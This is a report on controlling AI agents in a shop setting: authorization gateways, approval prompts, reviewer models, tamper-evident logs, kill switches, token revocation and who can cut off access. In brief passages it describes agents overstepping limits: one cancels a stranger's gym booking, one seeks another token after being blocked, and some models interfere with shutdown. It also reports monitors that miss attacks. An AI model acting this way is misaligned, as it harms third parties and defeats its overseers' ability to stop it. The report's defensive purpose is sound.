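Checking calls one at a time can still miss a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* argues that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent may be allowed to copy customer addresses into a spreadsheet and to share spreadsheets with a courier, but not to give the courier every customer's address. To catch the second step, the gateway needs a record of the agent's earlier calls and has to consider them when it decides whether to allow a new one.

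### Tying permission to the request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway built to limit the agent to what its user has just asked for. The gateway turns the user's message into a short-lived "certificate" listing the permitted kinds of action, the records they may affect and any limits on amounts. Text from emails, web pages and tools can't add to the certificate, and the certificate can't permit anything the agent's ordinary permissions forbid.

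The gateway uses the certificate twice. First, it hides tools the request doesn't need, so an agent asked to summarise some records never sees the tool for exporting them. Then, when the agent makes a call, the gateway checks the call's parameters and likely effect against the certificate. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50, the gateway rejects one of 2,350.

Zhu and Wang first compared the parts of this system in a small scripted test with seven attacks or ambiguous requests. A written instruction alone stopped none of the seven unsafe actions, hiding tools stopped five, and checking the calls stopped all seven. The test shows that hiding tools isn't enough, since an agent can misuse a tool it legitimately needs. The script always attempted the unsafe action, so the test doesn't measure how often a real model would ignore an instruction.

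They then ran the full system with three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the agents completed no unsafe actions. But the gateway accepted 40 unsafe requests as drafts for a person to review. Of these, 24 had an amount that was too high and 16 involved a deceptive tool.

In 108 trials with harmless requests, the agents completed no task outright. They produced a draft in 36 trials and nothing usable in the other 72. In 67 of those 72, the model had written an invalid call, so these weren't false refusals in the usual sense. In a separate scripted test with correct certificates, the gateway sent 14 of 102 harmless requests back for clarification, though some of the 102 were vague.

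The main difficulty was writing accurate certificates. The models identified the kind of action correctly 73 to 85 percent of the time, but the exact records only 18 to 58 percent of the time. When Zhu and Wang re-scored the recorded trials under stricter rules, the number of unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but the number of useful drafts also fell, from 36 to 15.

Zhu and Wang didn't run the models without certificates, so the certificates may have contributed little to the result of zero unsafe actions. The gateway underneath already turned risky changes into drafts, and in a scripted test of 176 tasks it prevented every unsafe action without certificates. Certificates suit the shop better than they suited these tests, because the shop doesn't need a model to work out the limits. When an employee opens a customer's email, ordinary code can look up the order and fill in its number and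 price.

### How often people approve without reading

A draft or a confirmation box protects the shop only if the person reads it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent it reported in March 2026. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that vendors shouldn't treat repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

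To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people may do better with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative.

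One remedy is to ask only about risky actions. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Out-of-task actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 40% |
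| A model, which asks the user about risky actions | 10.0 | 46% |
| Rules the user wrote in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

Asking less often didn't make people more careful. Rules written in advance did worst, mainly because people set 114 of 140 rules to "ask me" instead of deciding in advance. They then approved most of the requests. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes that comparison less certain.

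Yan's participants still rejected far more unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Yan described each action in plain language, including the recipient or amount. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. A developer who approves `python3 setup.py` can't tell what the script will do.

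*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some involved both.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tries to fix the approval prompt by first running the command in a sandbox and reporting what changed. In one case, a database update that the user had requested also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic reviewer approved the command, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the new system blocked it. Approval took about three seconds and cost about two cents per task, hardly more than without the report. A sandbox can't test a real payment, so the shop's approval screen still has to show the warehouse's record and any earlier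 refunds.

At 60 refunds an hour, each of the shop's five employees would approve 96 in an eight-hour day. An attacker could send many plausible requests until the employees stop reading them. The shop could have the gateway approve small refunds when the warehouse has recorded the return, and ask employees about the rest. It could also insert occasional fake requests, which the gateway would block even if an employee approved them, and count how many the employees reject.

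### Letting a second model decide

Claude Code now uses a second model by default to check tool calls that might do damage. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' results, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. A fast first check flags suspicious calls, and a slower one reconsiders those. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

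The best argument for this arrangement is that a model doesn't get tired. In the study with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands and did no worse late in a session. In tests published in March, it blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff.

Other evidence for the reviewer is weaker than it looks. The outside firm Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models running with the reviewer, and none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average without the reviewer, so it had almost nothing left to stop. A comparable reviewer may have mattered more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where its use coincided with a fall in the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

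The reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In the misses, it usually identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

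An outside test had a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 percent of risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The failure came as much from which actions were checked as from the model's judgement. Many risky actions got through because they were file edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code doesn't send to the reviewer. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can inspect and undo them, but in some projects a file controls a live system.

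A stricter reviewer can block more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) tested a model-based check on 50 legitimate actions. The default setting blocked none, but the strictest blocked 18, mostly because a filter trained to recognise hostile text misclassified ordinary calls as hostile. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer users only a choice between constant prompts and a reviewing model they barely control.

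Anthropic says the reviewer isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. For the shop, a second model is most useful as an extra check that can refuse actions. It could flag a reply that promises a discount, which fixed rules would miss, but it should never be able to approve a refund that the gateway's code has rejected.

### What the log has to hold

Suppose the shop discovers in March that it paid for 30 kettles in January that nobody returned. To find out why, it needs more than a list of refunds. The NSA recommends logging the exact parameters of each call, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. Zhu and Wang add the request that started the task, the tools visible to the model, and the reason for each decision. Combined, these give the shop a record like this:

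| What the log records | What it helps the shop find out |
|---|---|
| The employee's request and the emails the agent read | Whether the instruction came from the employee or from hostile text |
| The agent, employee, model and software versions | Who was involved, and whether a recent update played a part |
| The tools available, with hashes of their descriptions | Whether a tool had changed |
| Every call with its parameters, including refused ones | What the agent tried to do |
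| The decision, the rule behind it, and what the approver saw | Which check failed |
| The result and the payment company's reference number | Whether money moved |

All log entries for one task need a shared number. The agencies warn that when several agents divide a job, scattered logs can make it hard to tell which component caused an error. For private text such as an email, a hash in the log can confirm that a saved copy is the one the agent read. Nobody can recover the email from the hash, so the shop also has to keep the original and give only a few people access to it.

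An agent that can write to the log can erase evidence of what it did, whether it is following hostile instructions or tidying up. The agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. The gateway should write the log entries and send them to a separate system where entries can be added but not changed.

A hash chain makes later tampering visible. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the link to the next. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, which is why the shop should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it, so the shop should compare the log with the payment company's records.

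Even a perfect log may not raise an alarm, because an attack can look like legitimate use, as Errico and colleagues note. The refund for the unreturned kettle looked legitimate, and the shop would notice it only by comparing refunds with warehouse records. It should do that every day rather than wait until March.

### When the gateway itself fails

A gateway that attaches every credential is also an attractive target. An attacker who takes it over could read the mailbox, look up customers, issue refunds and write false log entries to hide it. The NSA cautions that security proxies for MCP are still immature, especially for sensitive data.

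Errico and colleagues describe two failures in related software. The first was in mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads that connects users to remote tool servers. A flaw in it allowed a malicious server to run code on the computer of anyone who connected. The second was a bug in the tool server of Asana, a work-management company, that exposed data across customers' accounts. A gateway shared by several departments or companies could leak data in the same way.

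The shop can reduce the damage by having the gateway request a short-lived token for each refund instead of storing a permanent one. It can also run separate gateways for payments and email, and require two people to approve any change to the rules. The payment company's own limits still apply if an attacker controls the gateway, so a daily refund cap there is worth having even if the gateway already enforces one.

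The gateway can also stop working. If it fails closed, no calls go through. A gateway that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and those hours could fall on the busiest day of the sales. If it fails open, calls go through unchecked, so an attacker who can overload the gateway can disable the shop's checks. The agencies recommend that systems stop and refer uncertain cases to people, while keeping partial service where possible. During an outage, the shop can queue refunds and let employees make urgent ones on the payment company's website under their own logins.

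A gateway may also be running without enforcing anything. Zhu and Wang's gateway has a "shadow" setting that records which calls it would have refused but lets them through. This is useful for a trial, but if it is left on afterwards, the log will list refusals for calls that went through. The shop can check for this by sending a test refund that breaks a rule and seeing whether it is refused. It should then switch the gateway off for a minute and send a valid refund. If that refund goes through, the agent has another route to the payment system.

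## Cutting off an agent's access

Suppose an employee at the shop notices that an agent has been refunding kettles nobody returned, and closes the program it runs in. The model stops writing tool calls, but refunds can still go out. Ten are waiting in a queue, and the software that processes them has its own login. A sub-agent is still answering emails, and a scheduled task will restart the agent at six the next morning. If someone has copied the agent's payment token, they can still use it from another computer.

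Kelly, in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, writes that stopping an agent involves at least four separate operations: ending the run, withdrawing the agent's credentials, dealing with calls it has already sent, and stopping its sub-agents. Each takes place in a different system and can fail without affecting the others. Kelly's company, Waxell, sells software for stopping agents, but the shop's case supports this description.

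### The stopping procedure

The shop should write the steps down before it needs them.

1. Block the agent's new calls at the gateway. This covers every tool behind the gateway at once and needs no help from the agent or the payment company. The block should include sub-agents and any calls the gateway is holding back under a rate limit. The gateway should still accept replies to calls it has already sent, so that the shop learns whether those refunds went through.
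2. End the session by shutting down the host program from outside. Otherwise the model keeps costing money and may look for a way around the block, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for another token. A message asking the agent to stop isn't enough, because researchers have found that some models interfere with a shutdown to finish their task.
3. Revoke the refresh tokens, then the access tokens. The gateway can't block a copy that someone uses elsewhere. The refresh tokens come first because their holder could use one to replace a revoked access token. The shop also has to replace static keys, including any in files the agent could read.
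4. Disable the connection at each tool provider. Calls reach the provider whatever route they take, so this can also catch credentials the shop has forgotten. An employee should look there for anything the agent set up that runs without it, such as a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address.
5. Clear the queues and scheduled tasks, because other software will carry them out under its own login. The shop should move the jobs to a holding area rather than delete them, since some customers really are owed a refund.
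6. Stop the sub-agents and revoke any tokens of their own. The host program needs its own list of which agent started which, because a model may not remember them all.
7. Preserve the logs, the conversation and the contents of the queues before anyone restarts the agent, since a restart may overwrite them.
8. Check that calls now fail. An employee sends a harmless request with each old token, such as a lookup of a test order, directly to the provider. A test through the gateway proves nothing about the token, because the gateway would refuse the call anyway.

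Several people can share the later steps, but whoever blocks the agent's access shouldn't wait for any of them. An organization without a gateway should start by disabling the connection at the provider.

The last check is necessary because a reply confirming a revocation can be misleading. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies that a server sends the same success code whether it has cancelled a token or received an invalid one. An employee who leaves a character out of the token may therefore see a success message while the real token still works. An error 503 means the token probably still exists and the employee should try again.

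### Why a revoked token can keep working

Some tokens are only reference numbers. A service that receives one looks up its permissions on the authorization server, so a revocation takes effect at the next call. Other tokens are self-contained and carry their permissions, expiry time and a digital signature. The service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, which saves a request on every call, but it may accept a revoked token until the token expires.

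The number of calls an agent can still make is its call rate multiplied by the time left on its token. At two calls a second, that is 7,200 calls with 60 minutes left and 600 with five minutes left. The payment company's limit of 100 calls a minute would only reduce the 7,200 to 6,000.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce this exposure without any action by the service. But the agent has to fetch new tokens more often, and it loses access sooner if the login service fails. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for its own services and found that they made the services less reliable and more annoying to use without removing the risk. The annoyance matters less for an agent whose gateway fetches its tokens, so five minutes is a reasonable starting lifetime for tokens used to issue refunds.

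Microsoft's alternative is continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, notifies the services that accept its tokens, so those services can refuse the account's tokens before they expire. Without continuous access evaluation, revoking an account's sessions cancels only its refresh tokens. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an attacker's access token can then keep working for up to 90 minutes.

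The researchers, from the security company ERNW, measured how fast the notifications work. They triggered each type of event three times for each of four services and tried the token every ten seconds until the service refused it. The table combines their results with Microsoft's stated limits.

| How long a token may keep working | Source of the figure | Further calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|
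| 40 seconds | Upper end of most measurements for SharePoint and Teams | 80 |
| 5 minutes | Upper end for Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service | 600 |
| 15 minutes | Delay that Microsoft says may occur | 1,800 |
| 60 minutes | Microsoft's default token lifetime | 7,200 |
| 28 hours | Longest lifetime under continuous evaluation | 201,600 |

Three runs are too few for reliable averages, and one service, Microsoft Graph, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. But services consistently refused a token immediately when it came from outside a permitted range of network addresses. Where a provider supports such a rule, the shop can allow the agent's tokens only from the gateway's address, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere.

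Microsoft argues that the 28-hour token lifetime doesn't weaken security, because events now end access instead of a fixed time limit. Insinuator replies that this holds only if every relevant event triggers a notification that arrives immediately. If nobody notices the theft of a token, there may be no event, and the thief can use the token for 28 hours instead of about one. In the tests, only seven services issued tokens with the longer lifetime, and a setting called sign-in frequency shortens it again.

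A bigger weakness is that few services support continuous evaluation. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the researchers could inspect, 33 did. Even for those services, the program has to request a revocable token, and Microsoft's own programs often didn't. A thief with a refresh token can also request an ordinary access token instead of a revocable one, which is another reason to revoke refresh tokens first.

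An agent may have its own software identity instead of an employee's login, and support for early revocation is more limited for these identities. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft manages. An administrator can trigger revocation by disabling or deleting the identity. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes marking the application as compromised instead, but this too cuts off access before the tokens expire only if they carry the right label. Removing an account from a group is a poor way to cut off an agent, because the change can take up to a day to reach the services.

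### Standards for revocation and signals

The 2013 OAuth standard requires servers that implement it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends support for revoking access tokens. When a server can do both, it should cancel all the access tokens that came from the same approval as a revoked refresh token. Entra ID doesn't implement the standard.

The standard also lets a program cancel only its own tokens. If the gateway holds them, a security employee who suspects a theft has to work through the gateway or the provider's administration page. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a security tool or an identity provider could send to have all of a user's tokens cancelled at once. The February version was a draft due to expire on 29 August 2026.

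A revocation at one service may need to reach others. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final standards for sending security events between services as they happen. One of them, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines a "session revoked" event and covers "human or robotic users", which could include agents. Companies including Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted the standards. However, the standards help only if the receiving service accepts the events and acts on them, and Microsoft has no public interface that would let an outside tool provider join its system.

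The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't specify how revocation should work, as the NSA complained in its review of the November 2025 version. Some drafts recommend that tokens expire and be rotated, but the core specification doesn't require either. Two tool servers can therefore both follow that version, but after a revocation one might refuse the next call while the other keeps accepting calls for an hour.

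Revoking the token that the gateway presents to the refund server does not cancel the server's own credential for the payment system. Before connecting a tool, the shop should ask the tool's provider how long tokens last, whether the service checks with the issuer that they are still valid, and how to cancel every credential the tool uses.

### Partial and full stops

Sometimes the shop needs to stop only part of what an agent does. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. The shop's gateway could offer similar choices.

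| What the shop stops | What can continue | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Writes only | Lookups and drafts | The agent can still read private data, and a tool that only fetches web pages can send it out |
| One tool | Work with the other tools | The agent may reach the same result by a less safe route |
| One agent | Work by the other 19 | They may have the same fault |
| All agents | Work by employees | Customers wait longer |

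Stopping writes suits an agent that has misread the refund policy, because it can still draft replies for employees to check, but not one that may be leaking data. Stopping a single tool requires care if other actions depend on it. If the shop turns off the warehouse lookup, it should turn off refunds too, since agents in the experiments described earlier sometimes skipped a safeguard that had failed.

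TechTarget recommends shutting down only as much as the problem requires, and says that an unexpected bill or a faulty connection doesn't justify shutting down everything. That works when the shop knows the cause, but otherwise it is safer to stop every agent, because 20 agents with the same instructions and tools may all have read the same hostile text.

A full stop would also disrupt this shop very little. The agents handle about 60 refunds an hour, so during an outage each of the five employees would have 12 to do by hand, or one every five minutes. Under the shop's limits, 20 faulty agents left running could pay out up to 3,780.00 in the same hour. A company whose agents handle thousands of requests an hour couldn't shift the work to employees as easily, so it would have more reason to build precise partial stops.

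Someone also has to decide whether an agent keeps running while people investigate an alert. Axios reports that at OpenAI, responders to a serious alert have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This stops an agent from running indefinitely while responders are undecided, but an agent making two calls a second can still make 3,600 calls in 30 minutes. The shop could instead pause refunds automatically and investigate afterwards, since a refund that arrives half an hour late does little harm.

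A stop command can get lost if the network fails. TechTarget advises switching an agent to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its control system. Kelly describes a developer's version, in which the agent sends a regular signal and the system shuts it down if one is missing. This detects a crash or a broken connection, but a misbehaving agent can keep sending the signal. It would be safer for the shop's control system to renew the agent's permission every minute, and for the gateway to block calls whenever a renewal doesn't arrive.

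### What a stop can break

Stopping an agent suddenly can leave a customer with a cancelled order and no replacement. When the agent is only slow or expensive, the gateway can let it finish its current task and refuse new ones. TechTarget also describes a session quarantine, which suspends the faulty work without crashing the agent, so it can resume after a repair. When the agent may be leaking data or paying out money wrongly, the shop should stop it immediately, even if that leaves tasks half-finished, and have employees complete them.

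Other software may be waiting for the agent to finish. According to documentation for Waxell's own product, which Kelly cites, a program that waits only for "completed" or "failed" will wait forever if someone kills the agent. The host program should record the run as "interrupted" and pass that status on. It should also suppress the usual message that the work is done, or the shop's system might tell a customer that a refund is on its way.

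Some ways of cutting off access take longer to undo than to apply. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it, and Exchange Online takes 35 to 40. The shop can lift a block at its own gateway immediately. An employee who only vaguely suspects a problem should therefore block the agent at the gateway first and then investigate. If someone may have copied the agent's tokens, the employee should revoke them at once.

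The agent should restart in a new session, because the old conversation may still contain the text that misled it. The shop can allow lookups first, then drafts, and finally refunds. After an employee has removed the false jobs from those on hold, the shop should release the rest gradually so that hundreds of delayed requests don't reach the payment company at once.

### Undoing what the agent did

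Stopping an agent doesn't reverse its earlier actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. Some actions can be undone directly, for example by restoring the old text of a record. Others need a compensating action, a new action that makes up for the first one as far as possible.

| What the agent did | What the shop can do about it | What has to be ready |
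|---|---|---|
| Changed a delivery address | Put the old one back before the parcel leaves | A copy of the old address |
| Cancelled an order | Place it again at the same price | A temporary hold on the stock |
| Refunded the wrong customer | Ask for the money back | A record of the payment and a letter to send |
| Sent a false promise by email | Send a correction | A list of everyone who received it |
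| Sent private data to an outsider | Warn the people affected | Their contact details |

The actions in the lower rows are harder to put right because the result depends on other people. A customer may refuse to return the money, and nobody can make an outsider forget what they have read. For these actions, prevention matters more than a recovery plan. If the gateway holds each approved refund for ten minutes before sending it, an employee who spots a mistake in that time can cancel the refund.

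Restoring a backup of the whole database is quick but removes every genuine order placed since the backup. Reversing the agent's changes one at a time preserves those orders but takes longer. The shop can work from the gateway's log, checking before each reversal that nobody has changed the same record since then. An employee or separate software should do this, because whatever misled the agent may still affect it. Each compensating payment also needs its own request number.

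### The Australian gym booking

In August 2026, a man in Australia, whom ABC News calls Andrew, discovered that his agent could take an action it couldn't undo. He had asked the agent, built with the open-source program OpenClaw, to book his gym classes. Information Age reports that the agent got around the gym's limit on how far ahead members can book.

Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. As a test, the agent cancelled the first person's place on the list, then told Andrew that he was now third. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's explanation that the booking system had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations.

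Andrew asked the agent to put the person back on the list. It replied, "I have no way to restore them" (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*). The booking system apparently let one member remove another but not add them again. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the person would have had to rejoin at the back, and nothing in the account suggests anyone told them why they had lost their place.

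The story rests on Andrew's account and messages from the agent. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which has made many readers sceptical. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on the case the day after ABC's report, but its notice summarises the report and doesn't mention an investigation of its own. The mechanism is still plausible, because many systems have different checks for adding and removing an entry.

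The cancellation took a single call, so stopping the agent faster would not have helped. Andrew needed either a rule against changing other people's bookings or a working way to restore them. Gym staff might have been able to repair the list from their own records, but Andrew's agent had no access to those records. The shop should test each action and its reversal on a dummy order before letting an agent use it. If the agent can cancel an order but only a manager can reinstate one, the procedure has to include a manager.

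### Rehearsing a stop

A company uses its rate limits every day and soon notices when they fail, but it may not use its stopping procedure for a year. Kelly points out that in that time an update can change how the host program registers sub-agents or how a service accepts revocations, and nobody will see an error until someone runs the procedure. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners calls for regular tests of incident plans.

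The shop can rehearse with the fake refund server from its load test. It starts all 20 agents, gives some of them sub-agents, puts refunds in the queue and schedules a task for ten minutes later. One employee keeps a copy of a test token on a separate computer and uses it for repeated lookups. Another, who didn't write the procedure, then follows it. The shop should measure these times:

| Interval | What a long one may mean |
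|---|---|
| First wrong call to first alert | The monitoring looks for the wrong signs |
| Alert to the order to stop | Staff don't know who may give it |
| Order to the last call through the gateway | One copy of the gateway missed the block |
| Order to the last call the provider accepts | Tokens outlive their revocation |
| Order to the end of the last sub-agent or queued job | The list of running work is incomplete |
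| All-clear to normal service | Accounts or queues are slow to recover |

The time it takes to raise an alert and decide to stop the agent will often matter most. If those two steps take 15 minutes together, an agent that makes two calls a second will make 1,800 calls before the stop begins. Cutting the revocation delay from 40 seconds to 10 prevents only 60 calls. TechTarget's advice that a stop should take effect within a fraction of a second is therefore most useful when software triggers the stop automatically.

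Automatic triggers work only if the monitoring detects the problem. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The shop should therefore sometimes begin its drill with an undetected fault, such as false refunds that stay within every limit, instead of announcing that the exercise has started.

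The shop should repeat the drill at different hours and plan for the longest delay, because the times for Microsoft Graph varied so much between runs. It should also run one drill with the gateway unavailable and another with the login service down. After each drill, it has to confirm that the scheduled task didn't start and that the copied token no longer works.

The available survey evidence suggests that few companies trust their ability to cut off an agent's access. Kelly reports that only 5 percent of respondents in the *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* felt confident they could contain a compromised agent, and that 86 percent didn't enforce access policies for AI identities. Cybersecurity Insiders produced the survey with Saviynt, which sells identity-security software. Kelly describes the respondents as security leaders but doesn't say how many there were.

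Kelly thinks that most of the other 95 percent have a way to stop their agents but have never tested it from end to end. The quoted figures don't show whether that is true, because they measure confidence, not whether a way to stop the agents exists or how well it works. A company can run a timed drill to find out whether it can stop its agents and how long that takes.

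## Who has the power to cut off access

The shop can block an agent at its own gateway, but it doesn't control most of what the agent is connected to. Eight parties each have some shutdown authority, meaning both the ability and the right to stop an agent's access to a tool. Some can act without asking the shop, while others could stop the damage quickly but have no way of noticing it.

### What each party can stop

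The table applies to the shop's support agent. The times start when somebody decides to act. They are rough estimates of what the technology allows, and no supplier guarantees them.

| Party | What it can stop | How fast | What it can't reach | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (support employee) | The session on screen | Seconds, if the employee is watching | Queued refunds, scheduled tasks, copied tokens | The conversation and the approval requests |
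| Deploying company (the shop) | Every call through its gateway, and its own tokens | Seconds at the gateway, up to a token's lifetime elsewhere | Credentials that suppliers hold | Emails, orders, warehouse records, its own logs |
| Host-program vendor | The program, or one feature of it | Seconds if the vendor hosts it, days if users must install an update | Tokens used outside the program | Usage data, or whole sessions if it hosts them |
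| Model provider | The shop's account, or a model for everyone | The next model call | Tool calls the model has already written, and other providers' models | The text sent to the model, but not whether it is true |
| Tool provider (payment company) | The shop's token or account | The next call, if the service checks tokens each time | The agent's other tools | Refund requests, but not the emails behind them |
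| Identity provider | Employees' logins and new tokens | Seconds to more than an hour | Static keys, and services that ignore its signals | Who logged in, but not what the agent did next |
| Cloud host | The machines that run the gateway or host program | Minutes | Programs and tokens elsewhere | Traffic and computing use, but usually not their purpose |
| Government | Whatever a law lets it order a company to stop | Hours to months | Foreign companies, and models people have downloaded | What companies report or a court compels |

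Suppose the agents start paying false refunds at night. The payment company could stop the money fastest, whatever route the calls take, but it sees valid requests from a customer in good standing and has no reason to refuse them. The model provider has processed the email with the hidden note, but it can't check whether the goods came back to the warehouse. Only the shop can compare refunds with returns, so the shop has to alert the payment company and needs a way to reach it at night.

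Cutting off access can make things worse if the wrong party does it. If the model provider suspends the shop's account, the agents stop partway through their tasks, but refunds already in the queue still go out. If the cloud host suspends the shop over an unpaid bill, the shop may lose both its gateway and its logs.

A company may also have to deal with someone else's agent. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face had to respond before it knew who owned the agent. A company in that position can refuse calls and revoke tokens, but it can't end the agent's session or warn its owner.

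### Suppliers that restricted access

A tool provider can achieve much the same effect as cutting off access by setting a very low rate limit. In May 2025, Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, sharply reduced how fast commercial apps could read message history unless it had approved them for its marketplace. A new unapproved commercial app could make one request a minute, for at most 15 messages, so it would need about 46 days to read an archive of a million messages.

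Slack said it was protecting customers' data, and its new terms also prohibited copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. Slack exempted apps that a company builds for its own use. But outside products became much less useful to businesses that used them to search their own conversations, and Salesforce sells AI products that compete with them. In October 2025 Slack announced a search interface and an MCP server, which let outside agents work with its data again by looking up relevant messages without copying the archive, on terms that Slack sets.

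Model providers have withdrawn access too. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and mentioned a shortage of computing power. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, another company bought Windsurf, and Windsurf got the Claude models back.

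Windsurf's customers had done nothing wrong, and there was no security flaw. Customers with their own Anthropic accounts could connect those accounts to Windsurf and keep working. A company whose agent runs on a product built on someone else's model depends on a contract it has never seen, and a direct account with the model provider is an inexpensive safeguard against losing access.

A government can also force a provider to withdraw a model. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) states that the US Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both.

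### Amazon and the shopping agents

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant, which can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release in 2025 that it wouldn't allow the company's AI products into its store. The dispute centred on how the Assistant identified itself. A browser sends each website a short text, the user-agent string, that names the software, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the Assistant. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still let the same customer shop by hand.

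Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A judge barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the ban while it considered the case, then lifted it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may legally use online platforms for their users.

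The outcome of *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Judge Milan Smith explains that Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity itself probably doesn't. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

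Amazon had relied on an older case from the same court. In that case, the court held Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts, liable under the same law because it kept causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Judge Smith found the comparison imperfect, partly because the earlier court had assumed, without examining the point, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. The new ruling covers only the hacking laws and the facts in this record. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service.

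MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected another Amazon request to block Perplexity on 10 September. Ten days later, Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions they had accepted. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied more on contract law. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December a judge narrowed that complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

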